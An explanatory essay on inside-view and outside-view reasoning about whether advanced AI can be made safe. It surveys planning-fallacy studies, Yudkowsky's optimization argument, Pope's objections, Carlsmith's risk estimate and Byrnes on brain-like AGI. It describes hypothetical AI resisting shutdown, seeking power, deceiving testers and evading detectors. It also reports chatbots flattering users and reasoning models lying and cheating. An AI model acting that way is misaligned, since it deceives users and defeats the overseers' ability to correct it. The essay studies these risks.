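# Inside-view models and outside-view reference classes in judging whether AI can be made safe

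## What the two kinds of reasoning are and what they disagree about

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone can make it safe, and much of the disagreement comes from how they reason about an event with no precedent. Some start from how developers train AI systems, which is by optimization, a search process that, like natural selection, keeps whatever scores better on some measure. They argue that enough optimization produces systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. They add that almost any goal would give a system reason to pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve many others, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, and that pursuing these would bring it into conflict with people.

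Outside-view reasoning starts from past cases. Dangerous technologies killed people early on and became safer as engineers learned from the accidents, and societies have managed new risks that looked alarming at the time. Those who reason this way see AI as one more hazard and expect by default that people will learn to handle it.

In this dispute, pessimists think advanced AI is very unlikely to be made safe in time, and optimists think it is likely. Pessimists mostly rely on a mechanistic model, an account of a system's causes and steps from which one can derive its behaviour. Optimists often rely on the historical record. But pessimists also make historical comparisons, and many optimists hold views about how training works.

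### Two ways to predict a thesis

Suppose a student has to predict when she will hand in her thesis. She can count the chapters she has left, allow a week for each and add a few days for her supervisor's comments. This is an inside view, a judgement reached by reasoning about the particular case and how its parts work. Or she can ignore the chapters and ask how long earlier students took. This is an outside view, a judgement based on how similar past cases turned out. The earlier theses are her reference class, the set of past cases she compares with the new one. The share of them handed in by the date their writers had predicted is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class.

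Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured that base rate. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a best estimate of the submission date. The course coordinator logged the real dates. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and only 29.7% submitted by the date they had given. They had also estimated when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and only about half the students met them. The averages leave out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so they slightly understate how late the group was.

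The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979. People believe their own project will run to plan even though they know that most projects like it ran late. To study why this knowledge doesn't change people's predictions, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. Plans for the assignment made up 71% of the thoughts they voiced, past experience of any kind 7%, and possible obstacles 3%. When the students explained why they had missed an earlier target, they tended to cite temporary causes specific to that occasion, so they drew no lesson from it for the new task.

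Planning in more detail can make predictions less accurate. *Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay that brought this research into the debate about AI, describes an experiment in which Buehler and his co-authors asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. People who first wrote out where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. The essay also reports that Buehler's group asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project, and that 13%, 19% and 45% of them finished by those dates. A student who is 99% sure and right less than half the time has probably estimated her chance of success assuming her picture of the work is correct, and left out model uncertainty, the chance that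 the argument or model behind an estimate is itself wrong.

### From homework to policy

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) extended the idea to organisations in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that an inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic by anchoring them on plans and scenarios. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described an example from a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared, and Seymour answered that 40 percent had failed and that completion took seven to ten years. Seymour had known this all along but had not connected it with their own team's prospects until Kahneman asked.

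Planners have since turned the outside view into a procedure. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how the forecaster gathers a class of similar projects, finds how a quantity such as cost was distributed across them, and compares the new project with that distribution. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use of it on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

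All this gave the outside view a somewhat higher reputation than the original experiments justify. In a fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise with a deadline of one or two weeks. One group only predicted when it would finish, and it guessed 5.5 days but finished in 6.8. A second group first recalled how it had done on similar assignments, which made no significant difference. A third group recalled its past, worked out what date its usual habits implied, and described how events might lead there. On average, it both predicted and finished in 7.0 days.

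So the bias vanished, but individual forecasts became no more accurate, because the errors now fell on both sides. The typical miss, ignoring direction, was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the first. The base rate alone would have done worse than any of the three groups. The students reported that they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which would have meant predicting about 5.7 days for the one-week exercise and 12.7 for the two-week one, when the real averages were 4.3 and 9.1. The inside views were also informative. In the thesis study, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who named later dates tended to finish later, although the general level of the predictions was wrong. Buehler and colleagues thought that people should in most cases use both kinds of information, which is a more modest lesson than trusting the outside view.

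The direction of the bias also makes these results harder to apply to AI. The students were too optimistic about work they were going to do themselves. The closest counterpart in AI is a developer's plan to solve the safety problem on schedule, and the planning fallacy is a reason to be pessimistic about that plan. It gives no direct reason to discount an outsider's argument that the plan will fail. Kahneman and Lovallo's wider point, that people treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics, also applies to pessimists, but only if relevant statistics exist.

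### Many draws from one barrel

In 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether there are past cases similar enough to AI to base a forecast on. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) considered a forecaster who overrules a student's plan for an assignment. She knows the outcomes of many earlier assignments. The new one is about as similar to those as they are to one another, and roughly the same forces act in each. Predicting its outcome is therefore like drawing another ball from a barrel after a long run of draws.

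Hanson had looked at the growth of animal brains, then of human hunters, farmers and industry, and projected that a next mode of growth might double the economy every week or two. He had also warned that people would find excuses for calling the next transition an exception. Yudkowsky objected to that warning. He argued that four dissimilar transitions are nothing like a large set of homework assignments, so the homework experiments cannot show that a forecaster should take Hanson's number and ignore arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. He added that anyone can pick a different set of past events and get a different answer, a practice he called reference class tennis.

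In the discussion below the essay, Hanson denied that he had tried to stop anyone from arguing, and pointed to how much he had written on the subject besides that one projection. He also wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and differ in the abstractions they use. An outside view uses surface features that people already know to be informative, while an inside view uses internal features and longer chains of inference. He thought the real issue was how well grounded those are, and he wanted to see the track record of earlier attempts to reason with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

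Yudkowsky seems right about what the experiments cover. Nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI and what happened to them. This lack of precedents weakens the outside view, but it doesn't make any particular inside view more reliable. The pessimists have the same problem, since people also judge a mechanistic model by whether it predicts outcomes they can check.

### How the term spread

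By 2021 the meaning of "outside view" had changed a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, had learned the distinction between inside and outside views from *Superforecasting*, a book about superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. At first he urged others to use the outside view more. Two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked people to drop the term. The essay opens with a remark he had come across, that since no one has ever seen artificial general intelligence take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view would work well if there had been many such events.

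Kokotajlo listed what people did under the name, from memory of hundreds of conversations:

- They extrapolated trends, for instance in world economic output.
- They deferred to expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom.
- They averaged several methods, with weights chosen by intuition.
- They shifted an estimate by feel to offset a suspected bias.
- They marked a claim down because it sounded like science fiction.
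- They cited a "prior" that came from nothing more than a hunch.

His list of things people called the "outside view" included reference classes, but he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved one. He noted that people sometimes treated loose analogies as reference classes, though a proper class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. People used "inside view" just as broadly, and Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on his lists for both terms. In the paper to which he traced "outside view", the term had a much narrower meaning, a focus on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

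He accepted most of these methods when used appropriately, but he objected to people using evidence for one method to support another. Psychologists had shown that looking up similar past tasks corrects a bias in people's predictions about their own. People then cited this research to support a feeling that AI risk sounds weird, though none of the experiments had tested that kind of feeling.

Two readers defended the broad usage. One, reviewing the essay, pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes to retire those words. This reviewer thought it was enough to ask speakers what they mean, and that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan that made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but still favored tabooing the term. The other reader argued that the two lists differ in a real way, because the outside methods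 rely on patterns, while the inside methods rely on mechanisms and involve specific claims about how things work. This reader thought the labels mark that difference without implying that the outside methods are scientifically supported.

That last description fits the AI debate fairly well, since one side talks about mechanisms and the other about patterns. But it gives the same name to a table of 200 finished projects and a sense that doomsayers are usually wrong, which makes it hard to decide how much weight a pattern deserves. From here on, "outside view" and "inside view" therefore keep the narrow meanings they had for the student and her thesis, and trends, surveys, hunches and deference are called by their own names. An argument from the history of dangerous technologies is an outside view in this sense. Its strength depends on how many cases it includes and how closely they resemble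 AI, which is disputed.

### What "made safe" means

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Systems can be misaligned in small ways, as when a chatbot flatters a user who wanted criticism, and nobody in this dispute expects such faults to disappear entirely. Making AI safe here means getting alignment good enough, and soon enough, to avoid an existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and a permanent collapse or loss of control. Studies define the term differently, so two estimates of "existential risk" may measure different things.

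For pessimists, "soon enough" means before the first critical try, which is the first time an AI system is able to cause an irreversible catastrophe if it is misaligned. If that try goes wrong, an alignment method that researchers perfect a year later comes too late.

Whether AI can be made safe is a separate question from when powerful AI will arrive, though people often discuss them together. Hanson's growth modes and Cotra's model are both mainly about speed and dates. The chance of a catastrophe by some year is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it is misaligned badly enough to cause one. If one forecaster puts these at 20% and 90%, and another at 90% and 20%, both arrive at 18%. A survey that collects only the product can't distinguish them, even though the first is a pessimist about alignment who expects a long wait and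 the second is an optimist who expects the technology soon. The two factors affect each other, since an early arrival leaves less time for alignment research, but the pessimists' model and the optimists' record are arguments about the second factor.

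## The pessimists' model of optimization and goals

The pessimists' main argument is about what training does. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn to do most of what people do with their minds. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that researchers using current methods are not on course to build even that. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

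The argument has five steps:

1. Training selects behaviour, not motives.
2. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
3. A more capable system will meet situations unlike those in its training.
4. Almost any goal makes resources and continued operation useful.
5. A capable misaligned system will hide its goals or resist correction.

### Behaviour and motives

Developers train a modern AI system by gradient descent rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the system's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output scores better. The score depends only on the output, so any internal mechanism that produces the right output scores equally well. Yudkowsky concludes that developers have no general way to give a system a particular motive, or to check that it has one.

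He and Nate Soares made this case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, even if it is a crude drive. They give flattery as a likely example. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering the user, and some now seem to have an impulse to flatter, even when the user is at risk of psychosis.

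One objection is that training mostly works. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, a character called Simplicia argues that developers constantly train systems for very specific tasks, and that experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for something doesn't produce it. A pessimist can accept that training works in this sense, because doing a task well is a matter of behaviour rather than motives. But then the first step of the pessimist's argument is not alarming by itself, since a system with strange motives that always behaved well would be safe. The pessimist needs the later steps to explain why the good behaviour would end.

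Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, accepts part of the first step. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he writes that training a network on an objective almost never makes it want that objective. Language models predict text, but they don't seem to want to predict it well. If a prompt tells them that they can influence their future training texts, they don't simply choose the ones that would be easiest to predict. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that the training objective does not become the system's goal, but Yudkowsky expects the system to acquire something alien instead, while Pope expects it to acquire tendencies that resemble the examples in the training data.

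The second step is that the training data do little to settle which goal a model learns. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" both fit the data that developers use to train chatbots. The second goal may even fit better, because people who rate answers make predictable mistakes and, as *AGI Ruin* points out, the best explanation of their ratings also predicts those mistakes.

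However, the number of goals that fit the data doesn't show which of them training will find. Pope argues that the minds developers could realistically build occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network had nearly 30 million. He also notes that developers draw most of their data from human text, which makes the resulting systems more like people than one would otherwise expect. The image classifier is weak support because it had no motives to compare. The point about human text is stronger, and some pessimists accept it for today's systems.

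### Situations unlike training

A distribution shift occurs when a system works in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Yudkowsky argues that a large shift is unavoidable because developers cannot let a dangerous system try to kill them and then correct it. They have to train it while it is too weak to kill them. They also can't let it fail a thousand times at some enormous task in the real world. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions, where attempts are easy to repeat, to dangerous ones.

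Becoming more capable is itself a shift, because it gives the system new options. A system has no reason to consider overthrowing its developers until it could succeed, so earlier tests may never reveal whether it would try. Yudkowsky also expects capabilities to rise quickly at some point, breaking several safeguards at about the same time.

Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so a system's abilities may carry over to situations outside its training even if its good behaviour does not. He reasons that training corrects beliefs and goals differently. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. If a system's goal differs from the intended one only in situations that training never included, the system makes no mistakes during training, so nothing corrects the goal.

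In a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope tested this expectation against the history of the field. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and he did not expect any pair of them to conflict catastrophically. One of the techniques was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system towards answers that people rate highly. He expects a version developed on one generation of models to transfer fairly well to the next. The comparison is useful, but most of the advances on his list make training cheaper or more stable, so they provide little evidence about a system that becomes able to deceive the people training it.

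Steven Byrnes, a pessimist who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, accepts a narrower version of the third step. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he considers a system that keeps learning while it works. Rewards update the system after each action, so a new kind of situation soon becomes familiar. He sees two exceptions. One is an irreversible act, such as copying itself out of its developers' reach, where correction comes too late. The other is an experience the system deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse an addictive drug to avoid craving it. This version requires training to fail only in the few unfamiliar situations where failure is permanent, rather than in unfamiliar situations generally.

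### Power and correction

The fourth step is the instrumental-goals argument, which Yudkowsky puts as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A machine that wants to deliver coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever else it wants. He calls a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and he thinks corrigibility conflicts with the kind of reasoning that makes a system useful. He and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it. He compares training corrigibility into a capable planner to training a good calculator to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The calculator might learn the exception, but the exception would probably break on unfamiliar problems.

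This step depends on the system's goals. If it cares only about how the world ends up, power helps it achieve nearly any goal. Byrnes thinks a highly capable system could also care about what happens along the way. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend has this kind of preference, and can apply all her intelligence to it. An AI that wanted a person to end up powerful might lock him away somewhere safe and gather power on his behalf, whereas an AI that wanted him to stay in control throughout would presumably let him correct it.

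A commenter under Byrnes's essay doubted that Yudkowsky would disagree, but raised a problem with such preferences. An AI that only objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, while an AI that wants more people to live would give its successor the same aim. Byrnes thought wanting the world to continuously keep some property would avoid this problem, but he was less sure about wanting to be virtuous. Neither offered a way to train such a preference, so the objection shows that the fourth step could fail, not that it will.

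The fifth step makes misalignment worse than an ordinary fault. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that seeks influence and understands that its developers are testing it has a reason to behave well until they deploy it, so good test results reveal little about its goals. Developers might train the system against a detector for bad intentions, but *AGI Ruin* warns that this partly selects for bad intentions that the detector misses.

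Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but calls deception "a fairly specific behavior". To deceive its developers, a system has to care about what happens after deployment, expect enough benefit from deceiving them, and avoid detection by people looking for it. He expects weaker systems to deceive more clumsily first, which would give developers a warning. He compares this loosely to adults easily seeing through children's lies, but adds that practice with children's lies may not help against adults much cleverer than we are.

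### The argument from natural selection

Pessimists support the first three steps with an example from biology. Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Selecting for this alone over a very long time produced humans, who mostly don't care about their genetic fitness. They use contraception, adopt children and eat food that shortens their lives.

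In his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people are not born with the concept of genetic fitness and a desire for it. Such people would eat fatty food only while it helped them to reproduce, and they would not invent condoms or cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that animals had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. It was easier for natural selection to produce a taste for sugar, which led animals to nourishing food in the ancestral environment. Squirrels likewise hoard nuts without needing to know about winter. These desires were proxies for fitness, and they stopped tracking it once people had the intelligence and technology to satisfy them without increasing their fitness.

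In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and he notes that even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from genetic fitness. Contraception and much else then arrived in a burst. An observer who had watched people reproduce reliably for most of that time would have had little warning of the change.

Pope entirely rejects the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. His main objection in *My Objections* is that they change different things. Natural selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and reward circuits. People learn most of their values during their lives, and natural selection does not pass what they learned on to their children. Gradient descent changes the weights, which hold what the AI system has learned. Pope instead compares the genome to the training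 code, and the weights to the connections in an individual brain.

He also argues that natural selection could not have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it for a reward to attach to. An AI trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values.

His third objection is to Yudkowsky's frequent example of ice cream. Yudkowsky says that evolution trained people to want honey and gazelle meat, and that people then met ice cream in the modern world and wanted that instead. Pope replies that nobody was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. People who like ice cream grew up with it, ate it and found it rewarding. He describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they turned out differently. He concludes that AI developers should not reward bad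 actions. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers now often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

That admission largely supports the pessimists' second step, which was about rewards that fail to separate good actions from actions that only look good. But it makes the problem one of reward quality, which engineers might improve, and removes the reason to expect training to fail no matter how good the rewards are.

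Pope also disputes that human history is evidence for sudden gains in AI capability. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of it, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Human capability jumped when culture began to preserve some of this learning, and Pope sees no comparable waste to eliminate in AI development. He still thinks rapid progress is possible by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt.

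Pope concludes that once we understand why something happened in evolution, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most or all reference-class arguments. The objection seems right for large reference classes, where a forecaster can use the average without knowing what caused each outcome. But the pessimists have only human evolution, which Yudkowsky himself calls "the only case we know about" in which an optimization process produced general intelligence. A single case gives no frequency to measure, so it is useful only if its mechanism carries over to AI development, which Pope disputes.

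It is also unclear which case to use. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding, where the breeder chooses traits deliberately and can change her criteria when she dislikes the results. Pope thinks a person's learning over a lifetime is more informative than either evolution or breeding. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution somewhat sobering, but points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people control much of how they build AI. Yudkowsky would answer that breeding and upbringing both start from minds that evolution had already built, and that only evolution started from nothing. He complains that his critics rely on an inside view and label it an outside view. The evolution argument is largely open to the same complaint, because it illustrates a mechanism and can't supply a base rate.

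### Byrnes's future kind of AI

Byrnes reaches a pessimistic conclusion without relying on evolution in this way. He thinks programmers will get to write an AI's basic drives themselves, as a reward function, so there will be one step between their intentions and the AI's desires, compared with two in evolution. He is still pessimistic because he thinks nobody knows what reward function to write.

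Byrnes's argument concerns what he calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has built. It would learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to do whatever earns reward. Today's large language models learn mainly by imitation, because pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, teaches them to continue human text. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of the explanation for a skilled output is that a person would have written something similar. He guesses that a model's chance of producing a certain difficult proof might be practically zero before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this example, nearly all the work of finding the proof among possible strings of text happens in pretraining, and the later stages make the proof more likely.

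This explains why Byrnes thinks current models are generally as nice as they seem. Suppose that after pretraining 60% of a model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 5% is kind until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 35% is rude or incoherent. (The percentages are invented, but the reasoning is his.) Training on human feedback removes the rude or incoherent behaviour. The other two kinds look the same in training, so they grow to about 92% and 8%, keeping the 12 to 1 ratio they had in the human text. Reinforcement learning that rewards success by any means may then shift the ratio towards betrayal, and Byrnes cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

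A brain-like AGI would have no human text to imitate, so it would not start with a favourable ratio. It could learn from watching people that kindness gets results, but this would not make it want to be kind, just as understanding deer does not make a hunter want to be kind to them. If developers punished it for bad behaviour, it could learn not to get caught. Byrnes therefore expects such a system to scheme against people unless someone invents a way to make it value kindness for its own sake.

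Because Byrnes's case is about a future kind of AI, today's systems provide weaker evidence for or against it. If a chatbot behaves well, he can say he expected this from imitation, and if one misbehaves, that doesn't confirm his predictions about a system that learns differently. People can test some of his theory's predictions now, above all that models will become less trustworthy as reinforcement learning accounts for more of their behaviour, but its central claim is about systems nobody can examine yet.

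It also adds the premise that powerful AI will be brain-like. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and a 90% chance that brain-like AI will be misaligned, gets a 45% chance of misaligned AI from this argument and needs a separate one for AI that isn't brain-like. Byrnes argues that if language models do become AGI, developers will probably get them there with much more reinforcement learning and continuous learning, which would remove the features that make current models safe. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied under the essay, doubts that the change would be so sharp. He expects developers to move gradually between the two kinds of system and many of today's safety techniques to transfer.

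### From premises to a probability

A chain of steps is less certain than any one of them. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, someone needs to be about 99% sure of each step.

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked through an argument of this form in 2021. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity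 could realistically reach. The table gives his six premises, his probability for each assuming those above it are true, and the running product of those probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
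| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of Carlsmith's account resembles the pessimists' model. He thinks planning systems would have reasons to seek power, that deception could hide this, and that competition would push people to deploy systems they don't fully trust. He imagines engineered chimpanzees, smarter than humans, who will design vaccines and win elections in return for food. Some people would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose to those who didn't. He still puts the probability of catastrophe at only about 5%, because he doubts the third and fifth premises of his argument. He thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that tests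 would reveal many faults, and that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of humanity losing control.

The first premise is about when powerful AI will arrive. Without it, Carlsmith's figures give a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible. Changing only the third, fourth and fifth premises, to 90% each, raises the overall chance from 5% to 36% and that conditional chance from 7.9% to 55%. Two people can therefore share nearly the whole model and reach estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

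Carlsmith warned against trusting the exact number. With low and high values for the premises, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022, he raised that estimate to more than 10%. Complete certainty about the first premise, which concerns timing, would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he probably became more worried about alignment or people's response to failures as well as about timing.

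He had also tried to allow for two doubts that he called "outside view". He felt that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. Kokotajlo would object to the label, since neither doubt comes from a set of past cases.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating tends to produce low numbers whatever the subject, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting almost any claim into enough premises can make it look unlikely.

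Carlsmith discusses this problem and two related ones. First, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then earlier warnings did not lead to an adequate response, which is a reason to expect the next response to fail too. Someone who forgets this will assign too low a probability to the fifth premise. Second, a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if people build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He thought this might add a percentage point or two.

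The choice of stages is partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently and includes a separate condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. To check whether the number of stages had affected his result, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't consider this much of a test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. He also noted that using fewer premises has the opposite danger, since a single vague claim can hide several things that all have to be true.

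Pessimists also reply that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Suppose that people survive only if researchers find an alignment method in time, the leading developers use it, it keeps working as systems improve, less careful developers don't build something dangerous first, and governments respond well to warnings. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The calculation works the same way as Carlsmith's, but the conclusion is reversed because these are conditions for survival, whereas his premises must all hold for a particular catastrophe to happen.

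Soares has argued along these lines that there are many separate routes to ruin. Byrnes shares his pessimism but notes that many of those routes depend on the same assumption, that alignment is hard, so they are less separate than they look. Suppose, as a made-up example, that survival requires four safeguards to all work, and that there is an even chance that alignment is hard. Each safeguard works with probability 50% if alignment is hard and 95% if it is easy, or 72.5% on average. Multiplying those averages gives a 28% chance that all four work. The correct figure is 44%, the average of 6% if alignment is hard and 81% if it is easy. Ignoring the shared cause makes survival look much less likely than it is, just as ignoring it in Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe look less likely.

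Which list is right depends on whether one failed safeguard is enough to cause a catastrophe or people would notice and recover, not on the list's form. Carlsmith's estimate shows that this involves much more than the difficulty of alignment. Even if his first three premises are true, so that people have strong incentives to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, he puts the chance of catastrophe at only about 25%, because he expects people to correct many failures before they grow. Yudkowsky expects the first critical failure to leave nobody able to correct it.

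## How well the pessimists' model has predicted real AI systems

Nobody can yet check what an AI system will do once it can overpower people. But the pessimists' model also implies predictions about weaker systems, and pessimists wrote much of the model down before today's language models existed, so people can compare those predictions with how language models behave.

A correct prediction supports a model only if the outcome was less likely under rival models. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and then reads that a chatbot lied to a user. She thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy, so her estimate that alignment is hard should rise only from 50% to 53%. If the chances were 90% and 10%, it should rise to 90%. Most of the striking results of 2025 and 2026 are closer to the first case, where the result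 was likely on either view.

### Machines that take orders literally

Early writing about AI risk often imagined a machine with a goal that programmers had written in code. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did much to popularise the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might use advanced AI to write software, in a passage that *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* quotes. The programmer would specify a formal criterion of success, and the AI would search for a solution that met it. Bostrom warned that the solution might meet the criterion in a way nobody wanted, or that the AI might do damage during the search, for instance by removing anything that could interfere with it.

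Programmers now describe the code they want in ordinary English, and the essay points out that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet are good at doing what the programmer means. Its author once assigned a high probability to AI doom but changed his or her mind while reading Bostrom. The author still thinks AI could be dangerous for other reasons, but argues that many high estimates date from a time when people could hardly imagine a general intelligence that didn't maximize some formula. Researchers have since found simpler mechanisms inside small language models that don't look much like a search for the best possible outcome. One of them checks whether the current string of text appeared earlier and continues it the same way.

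### Whether pessimists expected AI to misunderstand human values

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that the behaviour of language models should make pessimists more hopeful. He distinguished specifying human values from making an AI care about them. Specifying them means producing something that can tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to doing the first. People can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer, or that pessimists had expected AI to lack an understanding of people.

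Barnett cited several texts to support his argument. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at such a task. He also found a 2010 exchange in which someone suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line.

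In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said his argument was about an AI's preferences. Human values are complicated, so developers would have to put something complicated into those preferences by an unreliable method. He compared improving an AI's predictions to smoothing the ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would not fix the main problem. The older texts support him here too. In a research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that developers must build a system to pursue their intentions, not just make it smart enough to work them out.

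Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim he had not made. Another reader tried to state what remained in dispute, saying that if human values are complex, a developer can't expect to hit on them by luck, but she can now write a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of his side. A sceptic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison seems too harsh, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system whose decisions it evaluates.

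Another comment raised a more serious problem, which is that as a system's model of the world improves, any goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that model, including goals nobody wants the system to have. The outcome therefore depends on whether training finds the intended goal more easily than the others.

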